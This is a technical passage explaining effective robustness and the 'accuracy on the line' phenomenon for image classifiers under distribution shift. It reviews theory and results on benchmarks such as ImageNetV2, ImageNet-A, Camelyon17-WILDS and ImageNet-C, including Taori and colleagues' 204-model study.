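The line is useful in practice because it separates robustness from scale. In three experiments, Miller and colleagues varied one factor at a time for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2. First, they changed the size of the models, the strength of regularization (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the settings of the training algorithm. Second, they tested networks after every pass through the training data. Third, they trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the training images. In all three, the original line still fitted with an R² of 0.99. They got the same result on CINIC-10, CIFAR-10 with fog, YCB-Objects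 and FMoW-WILDS.

A larger network, a longer training run or more images from the same source therefore raises shifted accuracy by about as much as the baseline predicts, so ρ stays near zero even when τ is large. The result also justifies widening the baseline with models trained on a fraction of the data, as Shi and colleagues do.

Taori and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet. They cut the number of training images by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and tested the resulting models on ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell with each cut, but effective robustness did not change. They then trained models on 500, 250 and 125 of the 1,000 classes and compared them all on the 125 classes they had in common. Accuracy changed again, but effective robustness did not.

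Training data may still affect robustness. Both experiments shrink ImageNet at random, so every subset contains the same kinds of pictures in the same proportions. A dataset from another source may contain viewpoints, styles or settings that ImageNet lacks, and some models trained on such data do rise above the line. Taori and colleagues mention another possible reason for the difference. Extra data might improve robustness only once a dataset is so large that standard accuracy has nearly stopped rising, and no subset of ImageNet could show that.

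### A Gaussian model of the line

Why should the trend be straight at all? Miller and colleagues derive a straight line in a very simple setting. There are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. The examples of each class form a round cloud, a Gaussian distribution with center yμ and spread σ in every direction. The shift moves the centers and changes the spread:

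μ′ = αμ + κΔ  and  σ′ = γσ

Here α is the factor by which the shift scales the useful signal, γ is the factor by which it scales the noise, and κ is the size of a push in a random direction Δ. (Miller and colleagues write β for κ, but β is the baseline function here.)

A linear classifier adds up the numbers in x with weights θ and answers with the sign of the total. Its accuracy depends on how far apart its weights place the two classes compared with the noise. With Φ for the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, the accuracies before and after the shift are

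acc1(θ) = Φ(m), where m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

acc2(θ) = Φ((α/γ)m + (κ/γσ) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term in the second formula is the same multiple of m for every classifier. The other term depends on how far the random push happens to lie along the classifier's own weights. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term nearly vanishes. The theorem makes that precise. For a classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

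|Φ⁻¹(acc2(θ)) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc1(θ))| ≤ (κ/γσ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

On the probit scale, shifted accuracy is thus close to α/γ times standard accuracy. Suppose that the slope α/γ is 0.7, because the signal shrinks by 30% and the noise stays the same. A classifier with 95% standard accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of about 87.5%. Similarly, 80% becomes 72.2% and 99% becomes 94.8%. The best of these classifiers loses 4.2 points and the weakest loses 7.8, but the shift multiplies each probit by the same factor, so their effective robustness would correctly be scored as zero.

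The bound is much tighter in high dimensions. With κ = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and a 95% confidence level, it limits the error in the 87.5% prediction to about 0.1 percentage points either way in 100,000 dimensions, and to about 3 points in 100 dimensions. Miller and colleagues simulated the 100,000-dimensional case and found that nearest-neighbor and other nonlinear classifiers also followed the line, although the proof covers only linear ones.

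Real images do not form the round clouds that the theorem assumes, and the theorem's line, unlike the real fits, has no intercept, so a classifier at 50% accuracy would stay at 50%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probit slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for ImageNetV2, so most of the loss comes from the intercept. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why models stay near a common line under a shift than at predicting how much accuracy they lose. It is also useful because its assumptions are explicit: the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models, the models have learned nothing about the shift in advance, and the noise keeps its shape.

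### Model similarity as an explanation

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the models' predictions and assume nothing about the shape of the data. Their premise is that image classifiers succeed and fail on much the same images. Pairs of ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than their accuracies would predict if their mistakes were independent.

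The dominance probability measures how similar two models are. It is the chance that the less accurate model classifies an image correctly while the more accurate one gets it wrong. It would be zero if the more accurate model correctly classified every image that the less accurate one did. Among the 66 ImageNet models from the replication study, it is below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

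If three models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of exactly zero, the second gets every image right that the first does, plus a batch that makes up 10% of the test set. The third adds another batch of the same size. The models' accuracies under a shift depend on each batch's share of the shifted test set. If the shares are 11% and 12%, shifted accuracy rises by 11 and then 12 points, so the three models lie close to a straight line. If the shares are 40% and 0%, the shifted accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

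Since similarity alone is not enough, Mania and Sra add a condition on the shift. For any three models, each mixed combination of successes and failures (such as "the first wrong, the others right") must be about as common in the shifted data as in the standard data. The share of images that all three get right, or that all three get wrong, may change freely. ImageNetV2 meets the condition if each mixed combination may become up to 31% rarer or 38% more common, with a further allowance of less than one percentage point.

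Limiting the shift to this size does not guarantee that models stay on a line either. Mania and Sra construct three models that again have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% but make their mistakes independently. A shift as large as the one to ImageNetV2 can give them accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line through the other two. If each better model had also been right wherever a weaker one was, the middle model could have been at most 5.5 points from the line.

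The Gaussian theorem explains why a line would be straight on the probit scale and gives its slope, but it applies to artificial data. Mania and Sra's conditions apply to any classifiers and can be checked on real predictions, but they assume that models are similar without explaining why. Their guarantee is also loose. With their ImageNetV2 figures and models ranging from 21% to 83% accuracy, it allows even perfectly ordered models to fall about 11 points from the line. Real models stay much closer to the line, so something beyond these two conditions must keep them there.

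If a shift is moderate in their sense, a robust model, meaning one well above the line, must correctly classify many images that more accurate models get wrong. A new architecture that learns from the same data and makes only some of the mistakes its predecessors made has little chance of doing that.

### Scattered models

Camelyon17-WILDS is the clearest case of a shift where shifted accuracy does not track standard accuracy. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a breast-cancer tumor, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% standard accuracy, Miller and colleagues found shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%.

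ρ can still be computed here. Baek and colleagues fitted a line to the same collection of models and got a slope of 0.373, an intercept of 0.046 and an R² of 0.263. That line predicts a shifted accuracy of about 74.5% for a model at 95%. Models with no special treatment would therefore have values of ρ between roughly −25 and +20, and a developer could report a large gain in robustness by training a few of them and picking the one with the highest ρ.

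Miller and colleagues tested several possible causes of the variation. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove it, so chance in individual runs is not the whole explanation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation either. Strong data augmentation, which distorts the training images at random, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. They also considered the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital, since a test set of near-duplicates contains less information than an equally large set of distinct images. They imitated this similarity on CIFAR-10 by filling either the training set or the test set with altered copies of a few images. Shifted accuracy varied much more when the duplicates were in the test set than when they were in the training set.

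The Gaussian model's assumption that the shift is unrelated to the differences between models probably fails here. Many classifiers can reach 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals while depending to very different degrees on color and staining, so a change in staining affects their accuracy differently. Researchers call a task underspecified when its training data allow many solutions that score equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

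The assumption about the shape of the noise fails in a case that looks much simpler. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, and Gaussian noise, the easiest to describe mathematically, has one of the weakest correlations. The usual version is isotropic, meaning that it adds independent noise of equal strength to every pixel. Natural images vary in a different way, since neighboring pixels tend to be light or dark together. If the matrix Σ describes how the original data vary within a class, a linear classifier's accuracy changes from

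Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ))  to  Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²))

when the shift adds isotropic noise of strength s. The added term does not grow in proportion to the first, so two classifiers with equal standard accuracy can lose different amounts. One that depends on fine detail, where images normally vary little, will lose more than one that depends on broad patches of light and dark. If the added noise has the same pattern of variation as the data, the whole quantity under the root grows by one factor for every classifier, and the line returns.

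Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 for the same models when the noise covariance matched that of the images. This is good evidence that the theorem applies, at least in part, to real networks, since its prediction held in a new experiment on data that are far from Gaussian. However, every corruption the team compared shows a straighter trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and they do not know why.

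### The bend in ImageNet-A

On ImageNet-A, ordinary models share a trend that bends sharply at ResNet-50's standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models below that level score close to 0.5%, the rate expected from random guessing among 200 classes. Above it, each additional point of standard accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

The cause is the filter that removed every photograph ResNet-50 classifiers recognized, so neither theory applies. The shift depends on the models, because one of them defined it. Mania and Sra's condition fails because images that ResNet-50 gets right are common in ImageNet but almost absent from ImageNet-A. Weaker models mostly succeed on images that ResNet-50 also gets right, so the filter removed most of the images they could have classified correctly. Better models succeed on many images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and the filter kept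 those images.

A similar thing happened with Swag, a language test that also excluded questions existing models could answer. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Rapid progress on a filtered test set is weak evidence of robustness, because a new model scores higher just by making different mistakes from the model used for filtering.

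Taori and colleagues fit two lines instead of one, which gives a usable baseline on each side of the bend. Just above the bend, however, the baseline is so steep that an error of half a point in standard accuracy changes the predicted shifted accuracy by about four points. A ρ of about four points is therefore not evidence of effective robustness for a model close to ResNet-50's level.

### Trends that run backward

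A trend can also be negative, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse under the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this deliberately by corrupting training labels. Their first dataset, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits that a network must classify as "below five" or "five or above". The digits' colors are correlated with the labels, but less strongly in the shifted test set than in training. Color is a spurious feature, meaning that it helps predict the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The team trained small networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Standard and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, shifted accuracy fell as standard accuracy rose.

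They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using a version of FMoW in which geographic region was a clue to the label. The correlation was positive with clean labels but negative when they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks to fit them all. Networks that saw the same noisy labels but did not memorize them, because training stopped early or the networks were smaller or more strongly regularized, still showed a positive correlation, though a weaker one than with clean labels.

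The explanation involves nuisance features, which are parts of the input that have nothing to do with the task. To fit a wrong label, a network must find something that sets that one example apart, and nuisance features are plentiful. They do little harm on familiar data. Under a shift that changes many of them together, their small effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier that uses n nuisance features with weights between m and M in size. Let a measure how strongly the shift pushes those features against the classifier on average, s the randomness of the shift, and c the highest score that the classifier gives to any example. If c is at most nma, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least

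1 − exp(−n(ma − c/n)² / (2s²M²))

The probability approaches 1 as n grows. More data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the team's simulations, adding data always raised standard accuracy, but it lowered shifted accuracy whenever some labels were wrong.

The backward trend is probably not a major concern for people who use ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's test labels to be wrong, and the training labels are unlikely to be much cleaner, yet accuracy on ImageNetV2 tracks ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly. The backward trend appeared only when spurious features, heavy label noise and complete memorization were combined. It is more of a risk for models trained until they memorize small or automatically labeled datasets.

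In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found backward trends without adding noise. They took ten networks that the Camelyon17-WILDS team had trained from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Repeating each training length ten times per network gave 1,000 models. For almost all the networks, longer retraining raised standard accuracy slightly and lowered shifted accuracy.

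The range of standard accuracies was narrow, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. This produced models with a much wider range of standard accuracies. Shifted accuracy first rose with standard accuracy, then peaked and fell as the models fitted the familiar hospitals more closely. The team also used ordinary training methods on five further datasets, recording the accuracy after every pass, and found some inverse correlation in four of them.

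An earlier large study reported no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues argue that it missed the pattern because of the models it sampled. They can reproduce the omission by keeping only the models retrained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together, which leaves a vertical band of points with no downward trends. Researchers usually test finished models with different architectures, and those may resemble one another more than their designs suggest. This is a fair criticism of any baseline that consists only of published models. However, Miller and colleagues also tested networks throughout training and found them on the line for CIFAR-10.2 and several other shifts, so the criticism does not overturn their results. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of longer training depends on the shift and needs to be checked each time.

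### Testing for a line without labels

Checking for a trend normally requires labels for the shifted images, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues found a check that doesn't need them. It uses the agreement between two models, which is how often they give the same answer, right or wrong. Computing agreement requires only the images. For more than 20 benchmarks, the team plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks on the shifted test set against their agreement on the standard one.

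When accuracies follow a line, agreements do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracies do not, neither do agreements.

| Shifted test set | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
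| FMoW-WILDS | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

The match in slope, which nobody had predicted from theory, is not exact. For CIFAR-10.2, the difference between the slopes is larger than the researchers would expect by chance. The match also appears only in neural networks. On CIFAR-10 with fog, random forests, nearest-neighbor methods and other older classifiers fall on the same accuracy line as the networks, but the agreement between these older classifiers follows a different line.

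Baek and colleagues use the agreement line to estimate shifted accuracy without labels, with an average error of at most two points where the line holds. This estimate cannot replace a measurement of ρ, because it assumes that the model behaves like the others, which is what ρ is meant to test. Checking agreement is most useful before labeling, when a researcher can run a few dozen ordinary networks on newly collected images and use the results to decide whether the images are worth labeling for a study of effective robustness.

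### Whether a clean line can reveal reliance on spurious features

A tight trend makes ρ easy to calculate, but it may also be a sign that the shift leaves out the failures that matter most. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays. Many of the patients in the training set already have a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. The model could score well by recognizing the tube and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

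Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, build a general argument on such cases. A spurious feature raises standard accuracy. If the shift makes that feature misleading, the models that rely on it most should have high standard accuracy and low shifted accuracy, which would spoil an upward trend. A strong upward trend therefore suggests that the shift left the spurious features more or less intact. They call a benchmark misspecified if researchers use it to test reliance on spurious features but its shift does not penalize that reliance. (Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for something else, a training objective that conflicts with shifted accuracy.)

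An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one condition under which a benchmark works, which is that the spurious correlations reverse under the shift or become weak enough compared with the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading benchmarks and found that most show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, these benchmarks came from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and the researchers advise choosing benchmarks without a clean line and not averaging results across datasets.

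This is a problem for effective robustness, which is best defined on the test sets that Salaudeen and colleagues consider least able to expose spurious features. Their argument seems right about the limits of what a positive ρ can prove. A model with a ρ of +3 on ImageNetV2 classifies more of those images correctly than expected, but that is no reason to trust it with X-rays or to think that it does not rely on image backgrounds.

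The argument is less convincing as evidence that spurious features do no harm on a test set with a clean line. A trend across models reflects the differences between them. If all ordinary models rely on a spurious feature to about the same degree, a shift that removes it will lower their accuracy by about the same amount, and the line will move down but stay clean. ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and rotations to remove such clues, may be an example. Models lose a lot of accuracy on it, yet Taori and colleagues still found an r² of 0.95. The similarity that Mania and Sra measured makes such a shared weakness plausible.

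In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compare accuracy across groups of images, such as waterbirds photographed on land. They require a useful benchmark to make ordinary training fail more on some groups than others, give different scores to different methods, and agree with benchmarks of similar difficulty. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, meets none of these requirements. The standard deviation of an ordinary model's accuracy across ImageNetBG's groups is only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Even benchmarks with large differences between groups can disagree, as when the method that scored best on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++.

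A strong positive correlation between standard and shifted accuracy can also hide groups of images for which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups. They found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted test set. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives a medical example from this work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

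A search through thousands of images will turn up some unfavorable groups by chance, so a group's size alone is not decisive. Groups that make sense to a human reader, as the X-ray groups do, are stronger evidence. A model's effective robustness ρ can be zero or even positive while the model gets worse on an identifiable group of patients, because gains on other patients offset the loss.

### When not to report effective robustness

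Teney and colleagues distinguish five patterns in plots of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy. The first two columns of the table follow their account, and the third applies it to effective robustness.

| Pattern among ordinary models | Likely reason | What ρ would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Accuracy beyond the trend, as intended |
| Vertical band | Training data allow many different solutions | Mostly differences between equally ordinary models |
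| Flat line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for anything to transfer | Little more than shifted accuracy minus a constant |
| No clear pattern | Many solutions, and a task that is hard to learn | Distance from an arbitrary line |
| Falling line | Standard accuracy rewards misleading features | A score against a baseline that drops as models improve |

Only the first pattern supports the usual reading of ρ. There is no sharp boundary between the patterns, but Baek and colleagues offer reasonable cutoffs, treating an R² of at least 0.95 as a strong linear trend and 0.75 or less as a weak one. For values in between, a better guide is how many percentage points ordinary models stray from the line at accuracies near that of the model in question. If they stray by five points, a ρ of three points is not evidence of unusual robustness. On Camelyon17-WILDS, ordinary models stray so far that no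 plausible ρ would be.

Researchers should also leave out ρ when the model's standard accuracy is outside the range of the baseline models, because there is no evidence that the trend continues that far. Someone who tested only models on one side of a bend like ImageNet-A's would not see the bend. ρ is also unsuitable for adversarial perturbations, because ordinary training gives almost no protection against them at any standard accuracy. With no rising trend to compare with, raw accuracy under attack is more informative.

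In all these cases, both accuracies are still worth reporting. Miller and colleagues recommend giving both, along with a scatter plot that includes other relevant models, so that readers can judge the trend themselves. Where the results of ordinary models scatter, the plot should include several training runs of each model and, if the number of training passes matters, several stages of each run. If the concern is a particular spurious feature, the most direct evidence is accuracy on images where relying on that feature gives the wrong answer, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest tube.

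## What the metrics showed on 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues introduced the two measures, and first applied them on a large scale, in a study they presented in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The study predates CLIP, and its most accurate network scored 88.3% on ImageNet, so its results show what the image classifiers and robustness techniques of that time could do.

### The models and the tests

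Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions and collected about a billion predictions, roughly 100 times as many as earlier studies. The networks fall into three groups. Ordinary models define the baseline. The second group has a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), unusual data augmentation or a modified architecture. The third group learned from far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

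The paper gives group sizes of 78 ordinary models, 86 with an intervention and 30 trained on more data, which add up to 194, not 204. The appendix lists the same 86 and 30, but 88 ordinary models. The smaller count probably leaves out eight networks trained on parts of ImageNet for the subsampling experiments, but that doesn't explain the other two.

The 213 test conditions are less varied than they sound. Most are image corruptions at one of five severities, and the 38 corruption types include only 20 distinct corruptions, because the team counted versions saved to disk as JPEG files separately from those computed in memory. The main analysis has only seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, the anchor frames of the two video sets, and the worst-frame scores on the same videos.

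### New photographs

On ImageNetV2, no model rose more than about two points above the baseline, and nearly all the clear gains came from extra training data.

| Extra training data | Networks | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with 11,000 classes | ResNet-152 | 2.09 |
| Full ImageNet, 21,841 classes | BN-Inception | 1.78 |
| Full ImageNet, 21,841 classes | Five BiT-M networks | −1.35 to −0.31 |
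| 1 billion Instagram images | Eleven ResNets and ResNeXts | 0.95 to 1.74 |
| 100 million Flickr images | Six ResNets and ResNeXts | 0.30 to 1.24 |
| 300 million Google images | EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 1.11 |
| 300 million Google images | ResNet-101 | −0.23 |

The amount of data does not explain the pattern. Noisy Student, a method in which one network labels extra images to train another, has a positive ρ, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images has a slightly negative one. Models trained on the full ImageNet collection have both one of the highest values in the table and the lowest. The Instagram networks are the most consistent group, and the larger ones typically have values of about 1.5.

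Ordinary models with at least 76% standard accuracy have values of ρ between about −0.9 and +0.5, and the Instagram networks are outside that range. Noisy Student's ρ of 1.1 is harder to judge. Its standard accuracy is 88.3%, but the most accurate ordinary model reached only 84.7%, so the baseline is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. Noisy Student lost 7.5, which is a small improvement given that it used about 250 times as many images as ImageNet has.

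As a group, the robustness interventions did no better than ordinary training. In the same accuracy range, their ρ values run from −1.2, for a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, to about +0.75. A possible exception is AdvProp, which adds adversarially altered images to training in a way that preserves standard accuracy. The AdvProp version of EfficientNet has a higher ρ than the AutoAugment version in all five sizes from B3 to B7, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, but a lower one in B1 and B2. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the consistent advantage in the five larger sizes suggests that AdvProp may raise ρ for larger networks.

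Some interventions raise ρ but lower standard accuracy, and τ is useful for judging them. A ResNet-50 trained on motion-blurred images has a ρ of 1.49, similar to the Instagram networks, but its standard accuracy is 67.5%, compared with 76.1% for the same network trained without the blur. With the ImageNetV2 line that Baek and colleagues fitted as the baseline, its τ is almost −8, which means it is less accurate on new photographs than the network trained without the blur.

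The network with the highest ρ, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, has a milder version of the same problem. Its standard accuracy is 76.2%, while a plain ResNet-152 reaches 78.3%. The same calculation gives a τ of about −0.6, so the plain network is probably slightly better on ImageNetV2 despite its ρ of only 0.27. The smallest of the Instagram ResNeXts improves on a plain network of the same design by both measures. Its τ is about +6, with about 4 points due to higher standard accuracy and 2 to higher effective robustness.

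Taori and colleagues found much the same on ObjectNet and on the anchor frames of the videos. Among the ResNet-50 variants, only models trained on more data had consistently positive ρ and τ across these test sets, and not all of those models did. According to *imagenet testbed*, the study's public code repository, a bug lowered the recorded standard accuracy on ObjectNet's classes by about one point until it was fixed in July 2021. If the error was similar for every model, it shifted the baseline and the models together and hardly changed ρ.

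### Video frames and adversarial training

The two measures differed most on the worst-frame scores, where standard accuracy is accuracy on the anchor frames. Adversarially trained networks lie well above the baseline, with an average ρ of 6.7 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because these networks are trained to give the same prediction when an image changes slightly, and neighboring frames differ only slightly.

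But the networks that gained this consistency lost accuracy. Among the ResNet-50 variants, the average τ was −8.5 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. A plain ResNet-50 changed its answers more often between frames, but it got more groups of frames entirely right on ImageNet-Vid-Robust because it recognized many more of the objects.

The equation linking ρ and τ gives a rough estimate of how much adversarial training helped and hurt accuracy under shift. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s have an average ρ of 4.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If the plain ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, their lower accuracy on the anchor frames reduced their accuracy under shift by about 12.8 points, and their added effective robustness offset 4.3 of those. On YTBB-Robust, the average ρ of 3.9 nearly offsets a predicted loss of 4.6. Adversarial training would look like a success on both video sets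 if researchers used only ρ. If they used only τ, they would see it as useless and miss that it makes predictions more stable and might be worth combining with something that restores accuracy.

Noisy Student came closer to that combination. Its ρ was 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. It was the only network trained on more data that had both high accuracy and substantial effective robustness on these shifts.

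A few kinds of data augmentation raised both measures on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. The table compares those results with the same networks' ρ on ImageNetV2.

| Corruption used to train ResNet-50 | ρ, YTBB anchors | τ, YTBB anchors | ρ, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6.9 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| Pixelation | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| JPEG compression | 5.4 | 6.3 | −0.21 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
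| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.21 |

The gain from JPEG compression is plausible, since online video is also compressed, but Taori and colleagues don't explain it and note that the benefit does not carry over to the other natural shifts. There is also reason to be careful with the YTBB-Robust numbers, because the baseline fits less well there than on the other sets and a bug made the recorded accuracies erratic for some models. The team fixed the bug in August 2021, but the values above come from the paper, which predates the fix.

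### Whether synthetic robustness carried over

Natural test images are expensive to collect, but the results for corruption-trained networks suggest that robustness to artificial corruptions can't be used to predict robustness to natural shifts. The ResNet-50 trained on four corruptions has a ρ of 13.3 on the corruptions of ImageNet-C but only 0.05 on ImageNetV2. Even among corruptions, training on one type seldom helped much with the others.

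To check this, Taori and colleagues calculated each network's ρ separately for the synthetic and natural shifts and correlated the two. They left out the ordinary models because their ρ should be near zero. When the synthetic test was average accuracy over all the corruptions, the correlation with ρ on ImageNetV2 was r = 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. When the synthetic test was adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

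The next table gives the correlations for all seven natural shifts and the highest correlation among the 43 individual synthetic tests. It uses the full results in the appendix, where the ImageNetV2 values are 0.25 and −0.04.

| Natural shift | Average corruption | Average attack | Best single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.56 (brightness) |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.48 (brightness) |
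| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 (Gaussian blur) |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.57 (Gaussian blur) |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 (ℓ∞ attack, smaller bound) |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 (ℓ∞ attack, smaller bound) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.16 (brightness) |

The video results are exceptions to the claim that synthetic robustness predicts nothing. The correlation is high (r = 0.84), which makes sense because both tests reward a network for ignoring small changes. But the correlation is between two values of ρ, and the networks that do well on both are largely the adversarially trained ones, which usually had a negative τ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A high score under attack therefore predicted stable answers but did little to predict whether a network would get more video frames right than its plain counterpart.

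In other synthetic tests, networks with high ρ under artificial fog or low contrast tended to have low ρ on the worst-frame scores, with correlations as low as −0.64. Taori and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks lose robustness to low-frequency corruptions such as reduced contrast, which change large areas of an image. They are also the networks that do well on worst frames, which probably accounts for much of the negative correlation.

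The 0.56 correlation for brightness on ImageNetV2 is less convincing than it looks. It comes from the version of the corruption saved to disk. Computing the same corruption in memory lowered the correlation to 0.34 on ImageNetV2, and from 0.48 to 0.11 on ObjectNet. The way the images were prepared must therefore contribute, possibly through JPEG compression, which earlier work had found to affect accuracy. The 0.56 is also the highest of 43 correlations, and the highest of so many usually overstates the true relationship.

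The low correlation on ImageNetV2 also needs caution, because most values of ρ there fall within a point or so of zero, and ordinary ResNet-50s trained in slightly different ways differ by about a point. With that much noise, even a real relationship would produce a modest r. I think the effect sizes are stronger evidence, since interventions that add more than ten points under corruptions add a point or less on ImageNetV2.

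### The saturation-trained network

Even a strong correlation would not show that training against a corruption improves natural robustness. An earlier study of YouTube videos reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on color corruptions (brightness, hue and saturation) and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues found values between 0.1 and 0.5 for comparable tests. They say the results probably differ because the earlier study did not remove the effect of standard accuracy, which raises scores on both tests, and because its video frames had not gone through the same manual cleaning.

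A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered color saturation allowed a direct test of whether robustness to saturation produces robustness to video. It lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test images were altered in the same way, while a baseline network lost 12. On neighboring video frames, however, it lost 18 points, almost as many as the baseline's 19.

The brightness correlation fails a similar test. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes has a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for a matching network without that training. So adding brightness changes to the training images does not give developers the benefit that the correlation across the whole collection suggests. A third factor, such as more varied training data, could raise both scores.

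### Averages over many corruptions

Taori and colleagues note that their result concerns averages over many corruptions, and that particular corruptions might still predict particular natural shifts. The choice of corruptions does matter. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and color distortions, according to whether training on one helped with another. Across 21 networks, robustness to one corruption correlated with robustness to another at 0.67 on average when both came from the same category, and at 0.10 when they came from different categories. An average that includes many kinds of noise and blur therefore counts nearly the same ability several times.

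They then built thousands of small benchmarks at random. The average correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.69 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories, and 0.75 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories. Two existing corruption benchmarks reached 0.86 and 0.92.

These figures measure something different from the 0.24 of the 2020 study, so they don't contradict it. Laugros and colleagues define robustness as the raw drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models on both synthetic and natural test sets. They write that the standard accuracies in their experiments are comparable, but this is hard to accept because their collection includes both an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an Instagram-trained ResNeXt, and networks of those types scored about 62% and 84% in the 2020 study. Their finding that varied corruptions make a better benchmark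 is believable, because it compares benchmarks on the same networks. However, the high correlations are not evidence that corruptions predict effective robustness.

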